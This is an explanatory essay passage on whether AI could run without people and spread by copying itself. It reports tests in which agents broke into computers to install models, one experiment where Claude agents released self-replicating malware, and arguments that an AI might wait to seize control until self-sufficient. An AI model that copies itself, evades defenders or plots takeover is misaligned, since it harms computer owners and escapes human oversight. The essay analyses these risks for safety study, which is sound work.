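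Part of the objection still holds, because each turn of the loop is slow and people still do some of the work in it. Some changes, such as new notes and tools, take only minutes, but the limits of the model that uses them have so far restricted how much they help. Raising those limits has usually meant training a new model, which takes months, or waiting years for a new chip design.

A feedback loop with slow cycles can still run away, but it gives people more time to notice and respond. If a model could usefully retrain itself as it worked, people would have much less time. Safety tests would also be less reliable, because the model in use would no longer be the one that was tested.

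## Could AI keep running and growing without people?

AI companies keep replacing their models and chips, but people make the new chips, install them and keep them powered. Without their labour, a feedback loop in AI would stop very quickly today, but it could continue if machines took over all of that work.

### What keeps a model running

A model runs on chips in a data center, and the chips need constant electricity. Batteries and diesel generators can keep a data center running during a power cut, but only until the fuel runs out. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, points out that people run the power plants and that the grid has many parts that break and need replacing.

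Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so pumps and fans have to run whenever the chips do. Technicians fix leaks, clean filters and replace worn pumps. They also replace failed chips, cables and power supplies.

AI chips last about five to seven years, according to AI Impacts, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, describes some of the steps. Someone has to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, and etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, which print tiny patterns using light. Only a few companies, spread around the world, can do each step. Machines do much of the routine work in a chip factory, but engineers still adjust and repair them.

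Those machines have their own supply chains. Other companies build the lithography machines from very precise parts. The machine tools that cut those parts come from still other factories, where skilled workers set up and test the tools. Miners, truck drivers, ship crews and mechanics keep all these factories supplied with metals, chemicals and fuel.

Suppose chips last six years on average and fail at a steady rate. If nobody replaced them, half would be gone in about four years. A fleet of ten million chips would need about 1.7 million new ones a year to stay the same size. But if everyone vanished tomorrow, the power would probably fail within days or weeks, and nearly all the chips would stop working while still in good condition.

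### When could AI become self-sufficient?

In January 2026, Cotra proposed "self-sufficient AI" as a clearer milestone than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which people define in many different ways. She means a population of AI systems that has the chips, factories, power plants and robots it needs to keep copying itself indefinitely, even if every human suddenly died. The population might first make its software more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, further growth would require mining, manufacturing and construction.

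An AI population that relied on human staff to run its power plants might not survive if those people died, even if it could have learned to run the plants itself. Cotra expects the AI industry to automate such work within a couple of years of AI being able to do it, because automation would be faster and cheaper.

Cotra thinks AI could become self-sufficient within five years, and more likely than not will within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance of that happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10–20% chance that it never happens. He gave these figures in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), a debate in the magazine Asterisk.

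Lee and Cotra disagree about whether robots mainly lack good bodies or good brains. Lee thinks robots' hands are far behind ours, which have many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Dancing looks harder but is easier for a robot. Cotra thinks the bigger problem is control, as it was for self-driving cars. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, provides some evidence for her view in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder notes that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to perform surgery. If a person can do a job through a machine, the machine's body is good enough for that job. But those machines were often expensive and specialised, so they don't show that one cheap robot could do every job in a supply chain.

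Lee also worries about durability. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts, while a robot might need a new elbow motor after a week. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced a worker paid $30 an hour. But if the robot lasted only one week, each hour of its work would cost about $180.

Durability also affects whether a population of robots could grow. The reproduction number here is the number of new robots each robot contributes before it wears out, based on its share of all the work of building them, including mining and manufacturing. If a robot contributes the equivalent of half a new robot a year, it has to last more than two years for the population to grow. If it lasted a week, it would have to contribute at a rate of more than 52 robots a year.

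The third disagreement is about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that workers never write down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves behind the machines and textbooks. He thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because the thousands of people who knew things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing would be gone. Cotra replies that companies would train AI on this knowledge because automating the work would be profitable. An AI system might also learn it by reading, experimenting and making mistakes.

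Lee doubts that replacing the workers would be so profitable, unless labor is limiting production. Cotra answers that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures many of them, can supply. Automation could help TSMC build more factories. The people in Lee's thought experiment, who must restart an abandoned factory with nobody to ask, also face a harder task than the one Cotra expects AI to face. AI that took over a working factory one task at a time could learn from the staff.

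They also disagree about how many people an AI population would need along the way. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI. She asked Lee whether the number could fall to a few thousand, with millions of robots doing the rest of the work and AI instructing the people through earpieces. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions. He expects robots to do 95–99% of many jobs, but the people doing the rest would have to be spread around the world. For example, a mine in Chile that needed a person for only 1% of the work would still need someone on site.

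Nobody has counted these people. Cotra would like researchers to map the whole supply chain, count the workers it needs and track how that number changes. This data would be a better guide than either forecaster's intuition.

### Machines that make their own parts

In the mid-20th century, John von Neumann described a machine that could reproduce itself. It floats in a "sea" of spare parts and follows instructions on a tape. It picks up a part, attaches it if it is the right one, and throws it back if not. After building a duplicate of its body, it copies the tape, puts the copy into the new machine and switches that machine on.

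Von Neumann also proved mathematically that a machine could reproduce itself in an imaginary world, a grid of squares that can each be in one of 29 states. *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), the report of a 1980 NASA study, warns that this world is far from real manufacturing. It also explains that a machine can make any number of "sterile" products without starting a feedback loop, but if it makes one copy of itself that can also copy itself, the process can become "explosive".

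Assuming a sea of parts leaves out most of the difficulty, because someone or something has to make a real machine's parts. Material closure is the share of a self-reproducing system's parts that it can make without outside supply.

NASA's study tried to design such a system for the Moon. In their description of the work, Freitas and Zachary (1981) propose landing a 100-ton "seed" factory. Its robots would mine lunar soil and melt some of it into paving. Other equipment would extract metals, make parts and assemble them into more machinery, all under a growing roof of solar panels. Freitas and Zachary assumed the seed could make another 100 tons of itself each year.

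According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), an earlier NASA working group calculated that an ordinary 100-ton factory would need 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, while a self-replicating one would need less than 20. NASA's head, Robert Frosch, supported the idea, but he left when the government changed in 1981, and NASA never funded the factory.

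Freitas and Zachary report that other studies found 90–96% closure achievable for space factories not designed to copy themselves. People on Earth would send up the rest, which Freitas and Zachary call "vitamin parts". These are light but hard to make, such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

The system can grow by itself only if closure rises from 95% to 100%. At 95% closure, every 100-ton factory needs 5 tons of parts from Earth. Ten doublings would turn one factory into 1,024 and require more than 5,000 tons of imports. If Earth sent only 50 tons a year, the machines could build at most ten factories a year, and their growth would be linear. Each imported ton supports 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20, tons of factory, and the same formula applies to neutrons in a subcritical reactor. At 99% closure, each ton would support 100 tons, but growth would still stop if the deliveries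 stopped.

The last few percent of closure are also the hardest to reach. Freitas and Zachary calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for every kilogram it made. In all three estimates, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil was enough for more than 90% closure. Full closure took 45 kilograms for a factory made from 18 chemical elements, and nearly 3,000 for one that used 84 elements, as American industry does. Most of the extra soil was needed to supply the rare elements.

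Parts can cause a similar problem. A factory that needs ball bearings needs a machine to make them, and that machine has parts of its own. Freitas and Zachary explain that the list of parts never ends if making each kind of part requires, on average, at least one new kind. If the average is half a new kind, a list that starts with 1,000 kinds ends at 2,000. The 2015 engineering paper *Are self replicating machines feasible* therefore considers standard parts essential.

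Self-sufficient AI on Earth wouldn't have to fit everything into 100 tons, as the lunar factory would, because world industry already makes all of its own machines. But it would have to replace the people who operate that industry. Microchips would also be a harder problem, because AI needs them most, while the lunar factory could import them in small quantities.

### How fast could an automated industry double?

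The yearly doubling that Forethought presented on its podcast comes from Binder's estimate. He used US government tables of purchases among 402 industries in 2017, and companion tables of the equipment and buildings those industries use. He calculated how fast the whole system could grow if robots did the work and nearly all the output went into expanding it.

Today, people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. An economy that built its own workers could put far more into growth. Binder estimates that its output would double in well under two years, even including the time it takes to build things. If people kept half the output, the doubling time would be about 20 months. Switching from fossil fuels to solar, batteries and nuclear power would bring it closer to two years.

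The model leaves out new technology, which could speed up growth, and the rising cost of raw materials, which could slow it. Binder thinks mining costs would matter little because mining is only about 1% of output.

Yearly doubling would also take time to begin, because today's economy has few robots and few spare machine tools. Binder expects total production to take several years to double after AGI arrives. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then double again in two more.

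His calculation assumes AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost, and he says current systems are not close to that. According to a post introducing Forethought's interview with him, his analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Lee could accept every number in the tables and still doubt that robots would be durable enough to do the work.

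### Humanoid robots in 2026

Manufacturers are shipping many more humanoid robots than they did a year ago, though estimates of how many differ widely. In The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026), Counterpoint Research estimates that just over 22,000 were shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, up nearly 300% on a year earlier. It expects more than 50,000 for the full year. But in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026), the head of a Chinese industry body says China alone shipped more than 40,000 in the first half. The figures may differ because Counterpoint and the industry body count different machines as humanoids.

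Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. The rise has begun, but it is weak evidence so far because few of the robots replace workers. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, an Epoch AI report by Denain and Rivière (2026), estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. Counterpoint expects service and industrial work to overtake entertainment and the collection of training data as the main source of demand over the next five years.

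Some robots do factory work. International Business Times' *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* (2026) describes an 11-month trial at a BMW plant in South Carolina, in which robots from Figure AI loaded more than 90,000 parts. They worked for 1,250 hours, about as long as one full-time employee works in eight months. This is a very small test of whether robots could run a factory for years.

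If robots suddenly became useful, manufacturers would still need time to produce them. Denain and Rivière find that the scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. Even if robot makers got the world's entire current supply, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. New robot factories would take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5–10 million is plausible. Their estimates leave out any help robots could give in building more robots.

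Suppose today's AI depends on 30 million people, which is one reading of Cotra's "tens of millions", and that each robot could replace one of them. Replacing everyone would take 600 years at 50,000 robots a year, but only three years at 10 million a year. This calculation ignores that robots wear out, which would lengthen these times, and that they can work nights, which would shorten them. The current number of robots therefore matters much less than how fast it grows and whether the robots can do the jobs.

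### Does dependence on people make AI safe?

AI Impacts argues that an AI system that killed everyone today would also doom itself, because nobody would be left to run the grid or make chips. A system with long-term goals would have a strong reason to wait until it was sure it could manage alone. It would have to practise making chips and running a grid to become sure, and people could notice that much more easily than deception.

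This argument is sound, but AI Impacts acknowledges that it wouldn't apply to a system that had no goal of surviving. The warning sign could also be hard to recognise. If companies automate chip factories and power plants for profit, AI will gain practice at running them in public view, but this will look like ordinary business.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disputes the claim that AI needs a working industry to survive. He imagines that everyone dies and leaves behind a single AI system as capable as von Neumann, running on one chip connected to a solar panel and controlling two robots. The robots collect chips and panels from houses and data centers, and every chip with a panel runs another copy of the AI. They also repair each other and build more robots from salvaged parts. This could go on for a long time, since solar panels can last 30 years and Byrnes thinks well-kept chips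 could last for decades. Eventually the copies could make new chips with a method that is much simpler than today's but slow, using millions of machines to compensate.

A critic objected that the power grid would collapse within days, but then accepted that a system with its own solar panels could rebuild, though with difficulty and perhaps over centuries or longer. Other objections are harder to answer. The first AI with these abilities may need a whole data center instead of one chip, and a few solar panels couldn't power a data center. An AI limited to the computing power those panels could support might also be much less capable than the scenario assumes.

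Scavenging uses up a fixed stock of chips, so how long they last is critical. Suppose the copies collected 200 million chips and used them all. If the chips lasted 20 years on average and the same fraction failed each year, about 16 million would still work after 50 years. If they lasted six years on average, only about 48,000 would. The AI could slow the decline by keeping some chips switched off as spares, but it would still have to learn to make new ones before the old ones ran out.

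Byrnes's scenario is therefore a good reason to allow that AI might someday need less industry than exists today. But it isn't evidence that current AI could survive without people, because no system has shown that it can repair its own robots and power supply for years, let alone build a chip industry.

Even complete dependence on people wouldn't prevent a runaway while people were around, because they would have reasons to keep supplying the loop without being tricked or threatened. An electricity company sells power to a data center because the data center pays for it, and a chip factory expands because it has more orders. Programs that spread on other people's computers would also run on power that someone else pays for.

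An industry could also grow enormously while still needing people. Binder considers a case in which robots can do 19 of every 20 tasks. If the people who had been doing those 19 moved to the remaining one, production could grow about 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This assumes that they could learn the work and get to where it was needed, which Lee's example of the Chilean mine makes less certain. The industry couldn't survive without people at any point during that growth.

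Cotra thinks AI systems could take over the world even while they still relied on people for important physical work. Their chances would depend heavily on how many people they needed. Forcing tens of millions of workers around the world to cooperate would be very hard, but if AI needed only a few thousand, a small group of willing or coerced people might be enough.

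## Can AI programs copy themselves and spread on computers that people run?

In tests, AI programs have broken into computers, installed working models there and used the new copies to continue spreading. A robot factory has to build new machines to multiply, but an AI program only has to copy a file onto an existing one, whose owner pays for the electricity and repairs.

However, every copy needs a computer to run on. A program can rent one, which takes money, or use one without permission, which usually works only until somebody notices.

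### The race between copying and removal

For these programs, the reproduction number, R, is the number of lasting new copies that each copy sets up. It excludes files that nobody runs and copies that someone deletes before they can do anything. If each copy makes new ones at a steady rate, R is the number it makes per day multiplied by the average number of days it survives.

Suppose 100 copies of a program are running, and each sets up a new one every 10 days on average. If defenders take 20 days to find and remove a copy, R is 2. The number of copies then doubles about every two weeks and reaches roughly 2,000 after two months. If defenders take only 5 days, R is 0.5, the number halves every week, and after two months there are probably none left. The same program can therefore spread or die out, depending on whether its copies last more than 10 days on average.

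An AI program that rents servers doesn't need to break into them, but its growth then depends on its income. If a suitable server costs $48 a day and a copy earns $60 a day from online work, the copy has $12 a day left over and needs 120 days to save the first month's rent for a second copy. The server company could close its account at any time during those four months.

### What the tests have found

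The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses a set of tests named RepliBench to measure the separate skills a program would need to copy itself and spread. The tasks include buying computing power and passing the identity checks that financial services require. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

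Models did best at getting money and computing power. They were worse at installing a copy on a new machine and keeping it there, and a program that can't do both has an R of zero. The institute also warns that its tasks are simplified, and that a real program would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. A program with a 60% chance of completing each of four steps would complete all four only 13% of the time.

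Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai made a much stronger claim in December 2024. They said two openly available models, from Meta and Alibaba, had crossed a "red line" by copying themselves without human help. Freiberger's *Why Your Local AI Just Learned to Self-Replicate* reports that the models succeeded in between 50% and 90% of attempts. The Fudan group later extended the claim to 11 of 32 systems, including some small enough to run on a personal computer.

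*Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a response on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the models copied their weights and the software around them, and adapted when they ran into errors. But it points out that the models did not meet METR's threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation", which also covers gaining resources and coping with new obstacles in the outside world. Copying files when nobody is trying to stop it is much easier than taking over a stranger's computer and staying there. It also questions how much the surrounding software contributed, since OpenAI's own tests had not found the same result.

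In 2026, the nonprofit Palisade Research tested whether AI agents could break into a computer, install a model and start it, so that the new copy could attack the next machine. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) describes the test as the first known demonstration of autonomous AI self-replication. The best success rate rose from 6% to 81% in a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

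Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the 81% success rate, but it was not copying itself. Antena 3's *Autoreplicarea inteligenței artificiale nu mai e SF* explains that Claude's weights aren't public, so Palisade asked it to install Qwen, an open model from Alibaba. Any further spread would have depended on Qwen's skills, and the two Qwen models that copied themselves succeeded in 19% and 33% of attempts. In one run, the better of the two spread across computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

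Even a program with a low success rate could spread if failed attempts only delay it. A program that tries once a day and succeeds 6% of the time has an R above 1 if its copies last more than 17 days. At a 33% success rate, they would have to last just over three days, and at 81%, a little more than one. But failed break-ins also alert defenders, so copies of a program that fails often might not last 17 days.

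Palisade had deliberately put weaknesses in the target computers. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He expected much less alarming results in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. The website Live in the Future adds that the targets all had chips capable of running a model and that Palisade had not installed systems to block intruders. In Palisade's public simulator, the number of copies doubles about every 53 minutes and reaches 13,000 within 12 hours, but Palisade presents this as an upper bound, not a forecast. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that agents can get into a real company's systems, though that is only one of the steps in self-replication.

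Another group of researchers, from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and ServiceNow, has built a prototype that uses an open model to break into computers, then uses those computers' graphics chips to work out how to infect more (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 467*).

Anthropic published the newest results in October 2026, after testing models on the kinds of cheap devices that people connect to the internet at home. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion weights could do the individual steps of self-replication but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2, a larger open model, completed it in simplified tests that left out some security steps. According to Wallstreetcn's *Claude团队又搞事*, it reached all eight test devices in four of five runs and seven devices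 in the other run.

But GLM-5.2 installed a model with only 8 billion weights rather than a copy of itself. Since models of that size struggled with the full sequence, the copies probably couldn't have kept spreading without GLM-5.2. Anthropic expects small models to manage the full sequence by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. That is a short extrapolation, but it only covers simplified tests, and real defenders could still keep R below 1.

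None of these results shows that models spread on their own initiative. Palisade explicitly told its agents to replicate, and the UK AI Security Institute found no evidence in its tests up to 2025 of models trying to do so spontaneously. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports a more worrying result from an Anthropic experiment. Three copies of Claude with conflicting goals were working on the same software and released self-replicating malware against one another. The malware was ordinary software and did not contain copies of Claude.

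A person could also start the loop on purpose. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents than about AI getting out of control by itself. Once a program started to spread, its R would be the same no matter who launched it.

### Why large models are hard to hide

Ordinary malware can be very small. The Slammer worm, which spread around the world in 2003, was 376 bytes long, shorter than this paragraph. A capable AI model may take up 100 gigabytes or more. O'Reilly says that sending that much data through a company's network after every break-in would almost certainly get the program detected. Uploading 100 gigabytes from a home connection at 20 megabits a second would take about 11 hours.

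The model then needs a computer with enough memory and fast enough chips. Few home computers have them, and companies that own expensive AI chips have good reasons to monitor their use. A larger model is better at breaking into computers and solving problems, but fewer machines can run it, and their owners are more likely to notice. A smaller model can run on more machines but may lack the skill to break into them.

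Several weak machines can run one model together. Wallstreetcn describes another part of Anthropic's research, in which researchers bought 15 Android television boxes for $55 each and split a model with 26 billion weights among them. The model ran, but produced only 0.39 tokens a second. Research agents in an earlier test produced 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours, which would take the boxes about 15 days. The researchers had also set up the boxes by hand on a single local network. Boxes in different homes would probably be even slower, because they would have to exchange data over the internet.

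Even a huge number of such devices would provide little computing power. Kimwolf, a criminal network, controlled more than 2 million hijacked devices at its peak. In groups of 15, they could run about 133,000 copies of the model, which at the measured speed would produce about 52,000 tokens a second in total. Wallstreetcn gives a higher total of 80,000 tokens a second and equates it with the output of 40 Nvidia H100 chips, or about five standard AI servers. Such a population of copies could be very hard to remove and could do a lot of damage, but it couldn't compete with an AI company at research.

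Some agents could spread without copying the model they run on. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that OpenClaw and similar agents consist of about 50 kilobytes of text, which gives a model its personality and instructions. An agent could send this text as easily as an email, and each copy would use a model that runs somewhere else. The copies would be easy to hide but would depend on whoever runs the model. A company that recognised them could cut off thousands at once, but they could keep running if they were able to switch to another provider or to an open model.

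For any of these populations to grow large, R would have to stay above 1 after the easiest targets had run out and defenders had learned what to look for. The copies would have to be skilled enough to continue on whatever hardware they could reach, and they would need a steady supply of new hosts or enough income to rent them. No published test has shown all of this together. Defenders don't have to catch every copy, because the population shrinks if R falls below 1, even while some copies are still spreading. To lower R, stronger default passwords, which British law now requires on connected devices, can reduce the number of easy hosts, and internet providers can look for television boxes that suddenly send gigabytes of data.

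### How far the comparison with viruses goes

The closest comparison is a biological virus, which can't reproduce on its own. It enters a cell, and the cell makes the new viruses. Viruses still cause epidemics, and an AI program could similarly spread very widely without being able to build a computer or run a power station. It would still need people to keep its host computers working, and like a virus, it would stop spreading if it damaged too many of its hosts.

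The comparison is weaker when it comes to size. The coronavirus that causes COVID-19 has about 30,000 letters of genetic code, which would fit into a file of about 8 kilobytes. A 100-gigabyte model is more than 10 million times as large, and most of the world's computers can't run it, whereas almost everyone could catch the virus at first.

A software company can send a repair to millions of machines in a day, far faster than any vaccination campaign. The owner of an infected computer can also erase everything on it and start again, which a doctor can't do with a patient. But many cheap devices never receive repairs, and a weakness in one device is usually shared by all others of the same model.

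Computer worms are more similar in these respects, and they have spread without human help for decades. But a conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so it runs out of hosts as people repair the weaknesses it uses. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic warns that an AI program could work out how to deal with devices it had never encountered. If so, repairing one weakness might slow the program without stopping it.

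However, copying doesn't make an AI program better. Unlike a virus's genes, a model's weights normally stay the same from copy to copy, so the thousandth copy has the same abilities as the first. More copies can do more work, but natural selection can't favor some over others unless something else makes them differ.

Notes passed from one generation to the next are one possible source of differences. Anthropic had a small model try to set up another model on unfamiliar devices, and Wallstreetcn reports that it succeeded 45% of the time in the first generation. Each later generation inherited its predecessors' notes on what had gone wrong, and the success rate rose to between 61% and 84% without any retraining. Advice from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, didn't help, because the small model couldn't identify what advice it needed. Inherited notes could therefore raise a program's R,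 but these notes passed on experience with particular devices, and the model itself became no more capable.

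## What do runaway loops in living things show about AI?

Bacteria, peacocks and people have all gone through self-reinforcing feedback loops, at least for a while. Writers on AI often cite such cases to support three kinds of claim, each of which needs different evidence.

A single living example can prove that something is possible, as birds did for heavier-than-air flight. Someone may also claim that a mechanism carries over from biology to technology. Aircraft wings do produce lift in much the same way as birds' wings, but engineers had to test wings to find that out, and flapping turned out to be unnecessary. Others use biology to predict how fast a technology will develop or how it will end up. Birds were useless for this, since nobody could have worked out the speed of a jet airliner by studying them.

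### Bacteria that could outweigh the Earth

*Escherichia coli* is a bacterium that lives in the gut. One cell weighs about a trillionth of a gram and can divide every 20 minutes if it has plenty of food. O'Farrell (2011), in *Quiescence*, calculated what would happen if the food never ran out. After one day, the cell's descendants would weigh about 4,000 tonnes, as much as a small warship, and within two days they would outweigh the Earth. Matching the Earth's weight takes about 132 doublings, or 44 hours, so the first day is more than half of the time needed.

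A lack of food ends this growth very early. At first, each cell in a colony uses the food next to it, and the colony grows exponentially. Once that food is gone, more has to drift in from farther away. According to *Growth of bacteria in 3-d colonies*, this food gets only a few thousandths of a millimetre into the colony, so only the cells near the edge can grow. If the layer of growing cells stays equally thick, a colony that doubles in width has eight times as many cells but only about four times as many growing ones.

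Bacteria also divide much more slowly in nature. *The distribution of bacterial doubling times in the wild* (Gibson, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) compares how many mutations *E. coli* picks up per year in the wild with how many per generation in the laboratory. It estimates that wild *E. coli* doubles about every 15 hours, though with a large margin of error. Even at that rate, the descendants of one cell would outweigh the Earth in under three months if they all survived. So in the long run, deaths must cancel out nearly all the growth.

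We can tell very little about how large a population of AI programs will get from how fast it doubles. A program whose copies double every hour has to stop spreading once it has filled the computers it can reach. Growth can also slow long before the total supply of a resource runs out. A data center may have to wait years for a grid connection in a country with plenty of electricity, much as a cell in the middle of a colony starves while there is food outside.

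*E. coli* can build a new cell from sugar and a few simple salts, which shows that a self-copying machine can make all its own parts. AI programs can't yet do anything similar, because they need computers that people build. Bacteria don't show where a runaway loop in AI would reach its limit, and that limit could be high enough for the loop to do a great deal of harm.

### Peacocks, parasites and arms races

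The biologist Ronald Fisher described another kind of runaway in the early 20th century. If some peahens prefer males with long tails, their sons tend to inherit the long tails and their daughters tend to inherit the preference. As more females share the preference, long-tailed males get more mates, which spreads the genes for both the tails and the preference. Fisher argued that the tails would grow exponentially until something stopped them.

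A very long tail takes energy to grow and makes it harder for a male to escape from predators. The loop stops making tails longer when males lose as many offspring by dying young as they gain by attracting mates.

Biologists have good evidence for parts of this mechanism. In 1982, Malte Andersson cut the tails of some male widowbirds and glued the cut feathers onto others, and the males with lengthened tails attracted more females. The experiment shows that females prefer long tails, but not that a runaway produced them. Some biologists think females often choose such ornaments because only a healthy male can grow and maintain them.

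An AI version would need the models that grade answers and the models that write them to change together. This could happen if a company used its models to grade the answers that train the next models, and each generation passed on a preference for long, confident answers. The grades would keep rising even if the answers became no more accurate. Genewein and colleagues describe a broader "evaluation problem" in which AI may improve faster than people can develop good ways to measure it. Self-improvement could then stall or degenerate. They consider this one of the most plausible practical barriers to the research loop.

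Fisher's runaway selection shows how a feedback loop can amplify a useless trait, but it gives no reason to expect a loop to make AI more capable. A test from outside the loop can stop the runaway, as predators do when they limit the length of peacocks' tails. For example, if an AI's code is judged by whether it runs correctly, sounding confident doesn't help.

In an arms race between a parasite and its host, each side's improvement puts pressure on the other. When Australia released the myxoma virus to control its rabbits in 1950, the virus killed nearly every rabbit it infected. But the rabbits and the virus both kept evolving, and neither wiped out the other. The surviving rabbits passed on their resistance, and less deadly strains of the virus spread because a rabbit that lived longer had more time to infect others.

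Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. With AI, attackers and defenders in computer security might both improve greatly while the number of successful break-ins hardly changes. However, arms races don't always stay balanced. A fungal disease has probably wiped out dozens of species of frogs and other amphibians because they did not evolve resistance in time.

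In some of these contests, one side can briefly grow faster than exponentially. *CRISPR-based herd immunity can limit phage epidemics in bacterial populations* models viruses that attack bacteria. As the bacteria multiply exponentially, each virus finds new ones to infect faster and faster, so the number of viruses explodes after a long delay. Immunity among the bacteria can end the epidemic. An AI program that spread by breaking into computers could grow this way only if the number of vulnerable computers was also growing and the program found them faster as a result.

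### How microbes changed the atmosphere

About 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen went from a trace gas to a lasting part of the Earth's atmosphere. Cyanobacteria, a group of microbes, had been using sunlight to split water and releasing oxygen as waste. *Timing the Evolutionary Advent of Cyanobacteria and the Later Great Oxidation Event* (Garcia-Pichel, Lombard and colleagues, 2019) notes that oxygen is toxic to all life, but that its build-up allowed animals and many other oxygen-breathing organisms to flourish.

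*An early origin of oxygenic photosynthesis delays the Great Oxidation* (Horne, Goldblatt and Kump, 2025) used a computer model of the air, oceans and rocks to study how oxygen built up in the air. At first, oxygen and methane destroyed each other in reactions driven by ultraviolet light, so the air could stay almost free of oxygen for hundreds of millions of years even though microbes kept producing it. But once oxygen reached about a millionth of today's air pressure, an ozone layer began to form. It blocked some of the ultraviolet light, so oxygen lasted longer, and the extra oxygen thickened the ozone layer. Over the whole transition, the average time an oxygen molecule stayed in the air rose about a thousandfold.

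The rise slowed sharply when oxygen reached about a thousandth of today's air pressure, because reactions with material in rocks on land had begun to use up oxygen and a more productive biosphere was making more methane. In the model, the new balance lasted until about a billion years ago. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* gives a higher oxygen level after the event, probably about 1% of the atmosphere. It also links the event to severe ice ages, in which ice came close to the equator, because oxygen removed methane that had been keeping the planet warm.

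In Horne and colleagues' standard run, oxygen-producing microbes appear 3.5 billion years ago, 1.1 billion years before the atmosphere changes. The real dates are uncertain. *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event* dates the start of the event to between 2.32 and 2.22 billion years ago and reports chemical evidence that oxygen production began up to about 600 million years earlier.

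In the model, the earlier the microbes began to produce oxygen, the longer the atmosphere took to change. Early microbes ran short of phosphorus, a nutrient that reaches the sea mostly from weathered rock on land, because there was still little land. Without microbes that could turn nitrogen from the air into a usable nutrient, the atmosphere didn't change until fungi colonised the land about 750 million years ago.

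The Great Oxidation shows that living things can transform a planet without intending to. An AI system could likewise harm people without planning to, if the harm was a side effect of something it did on a large enough scale. The event also shows that a loop can stay inactive for a very long time and then run away once conditions pass a threshold, so a long period of calm doesn't prove that a loop will never run away.

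But we can't infer from this case how fast AI could change the world, or whether it will get the chance. Cyanobacteria got all their energy from sunlight and reproduced on their own, whereas AI still relies on human industry. Their runaway also depended on their waste product, oxygen, which made its own build-up easier by forming the ozone layer. Anyone who expects a similar tipping point in AI needs to identify what would have a comparable effect.

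### Thirty-eight years of evolution in twelve flasks

The best evidence on how evolutionary improvement changes over time comes from an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988. He put *E. coli* into 12 flasks containing a small amount of sugar. Every day, a researcher moves 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows a hundredfold over about 6.6 generations and then runs out of food. The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations so they can later revive old bacteria and compare them with their descendants. By November 2025, the experiment had passed 82,000 generations, according to *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU* (Mauger, 2025).

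The researchers measure fitness by putting two kinds of bacteria in the same flask and comparing how fast each grows. Improvement was quick at first and then slowed. This could have meant that the bacteria were approaching a limit, so the team compared two formulas. One has a ceiling at about 1.7 times the ancestor's fitness. The other has no ceiling:

fitness = (0.00515 × generations + 1)^0.095

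*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) tested the formulas with more than 1,100 competitions. It used nine of the populations because the standard test no longer worked for the other three. Fitness rose by 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000. The formula without a ceiling had predicted 3.9%, and the one with a ceiling 1.3%.

But growth without a ceiling can be extremely slow. Under the better formula, ten times as many generations bring only about 24% more fitness. After a million generations, which would take more than 400 years, the bacteria would be about 2.25 times as fit as their ancestor.

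*What is adaptation by natural selection?* gives two reasons for the slowdown. A helpful mutation brings a smaller advantage to bacteria that are already fit. When several helpful mutations arise in different cells at the same time, the cells' descendants compete, which slows the spread of each mutation.

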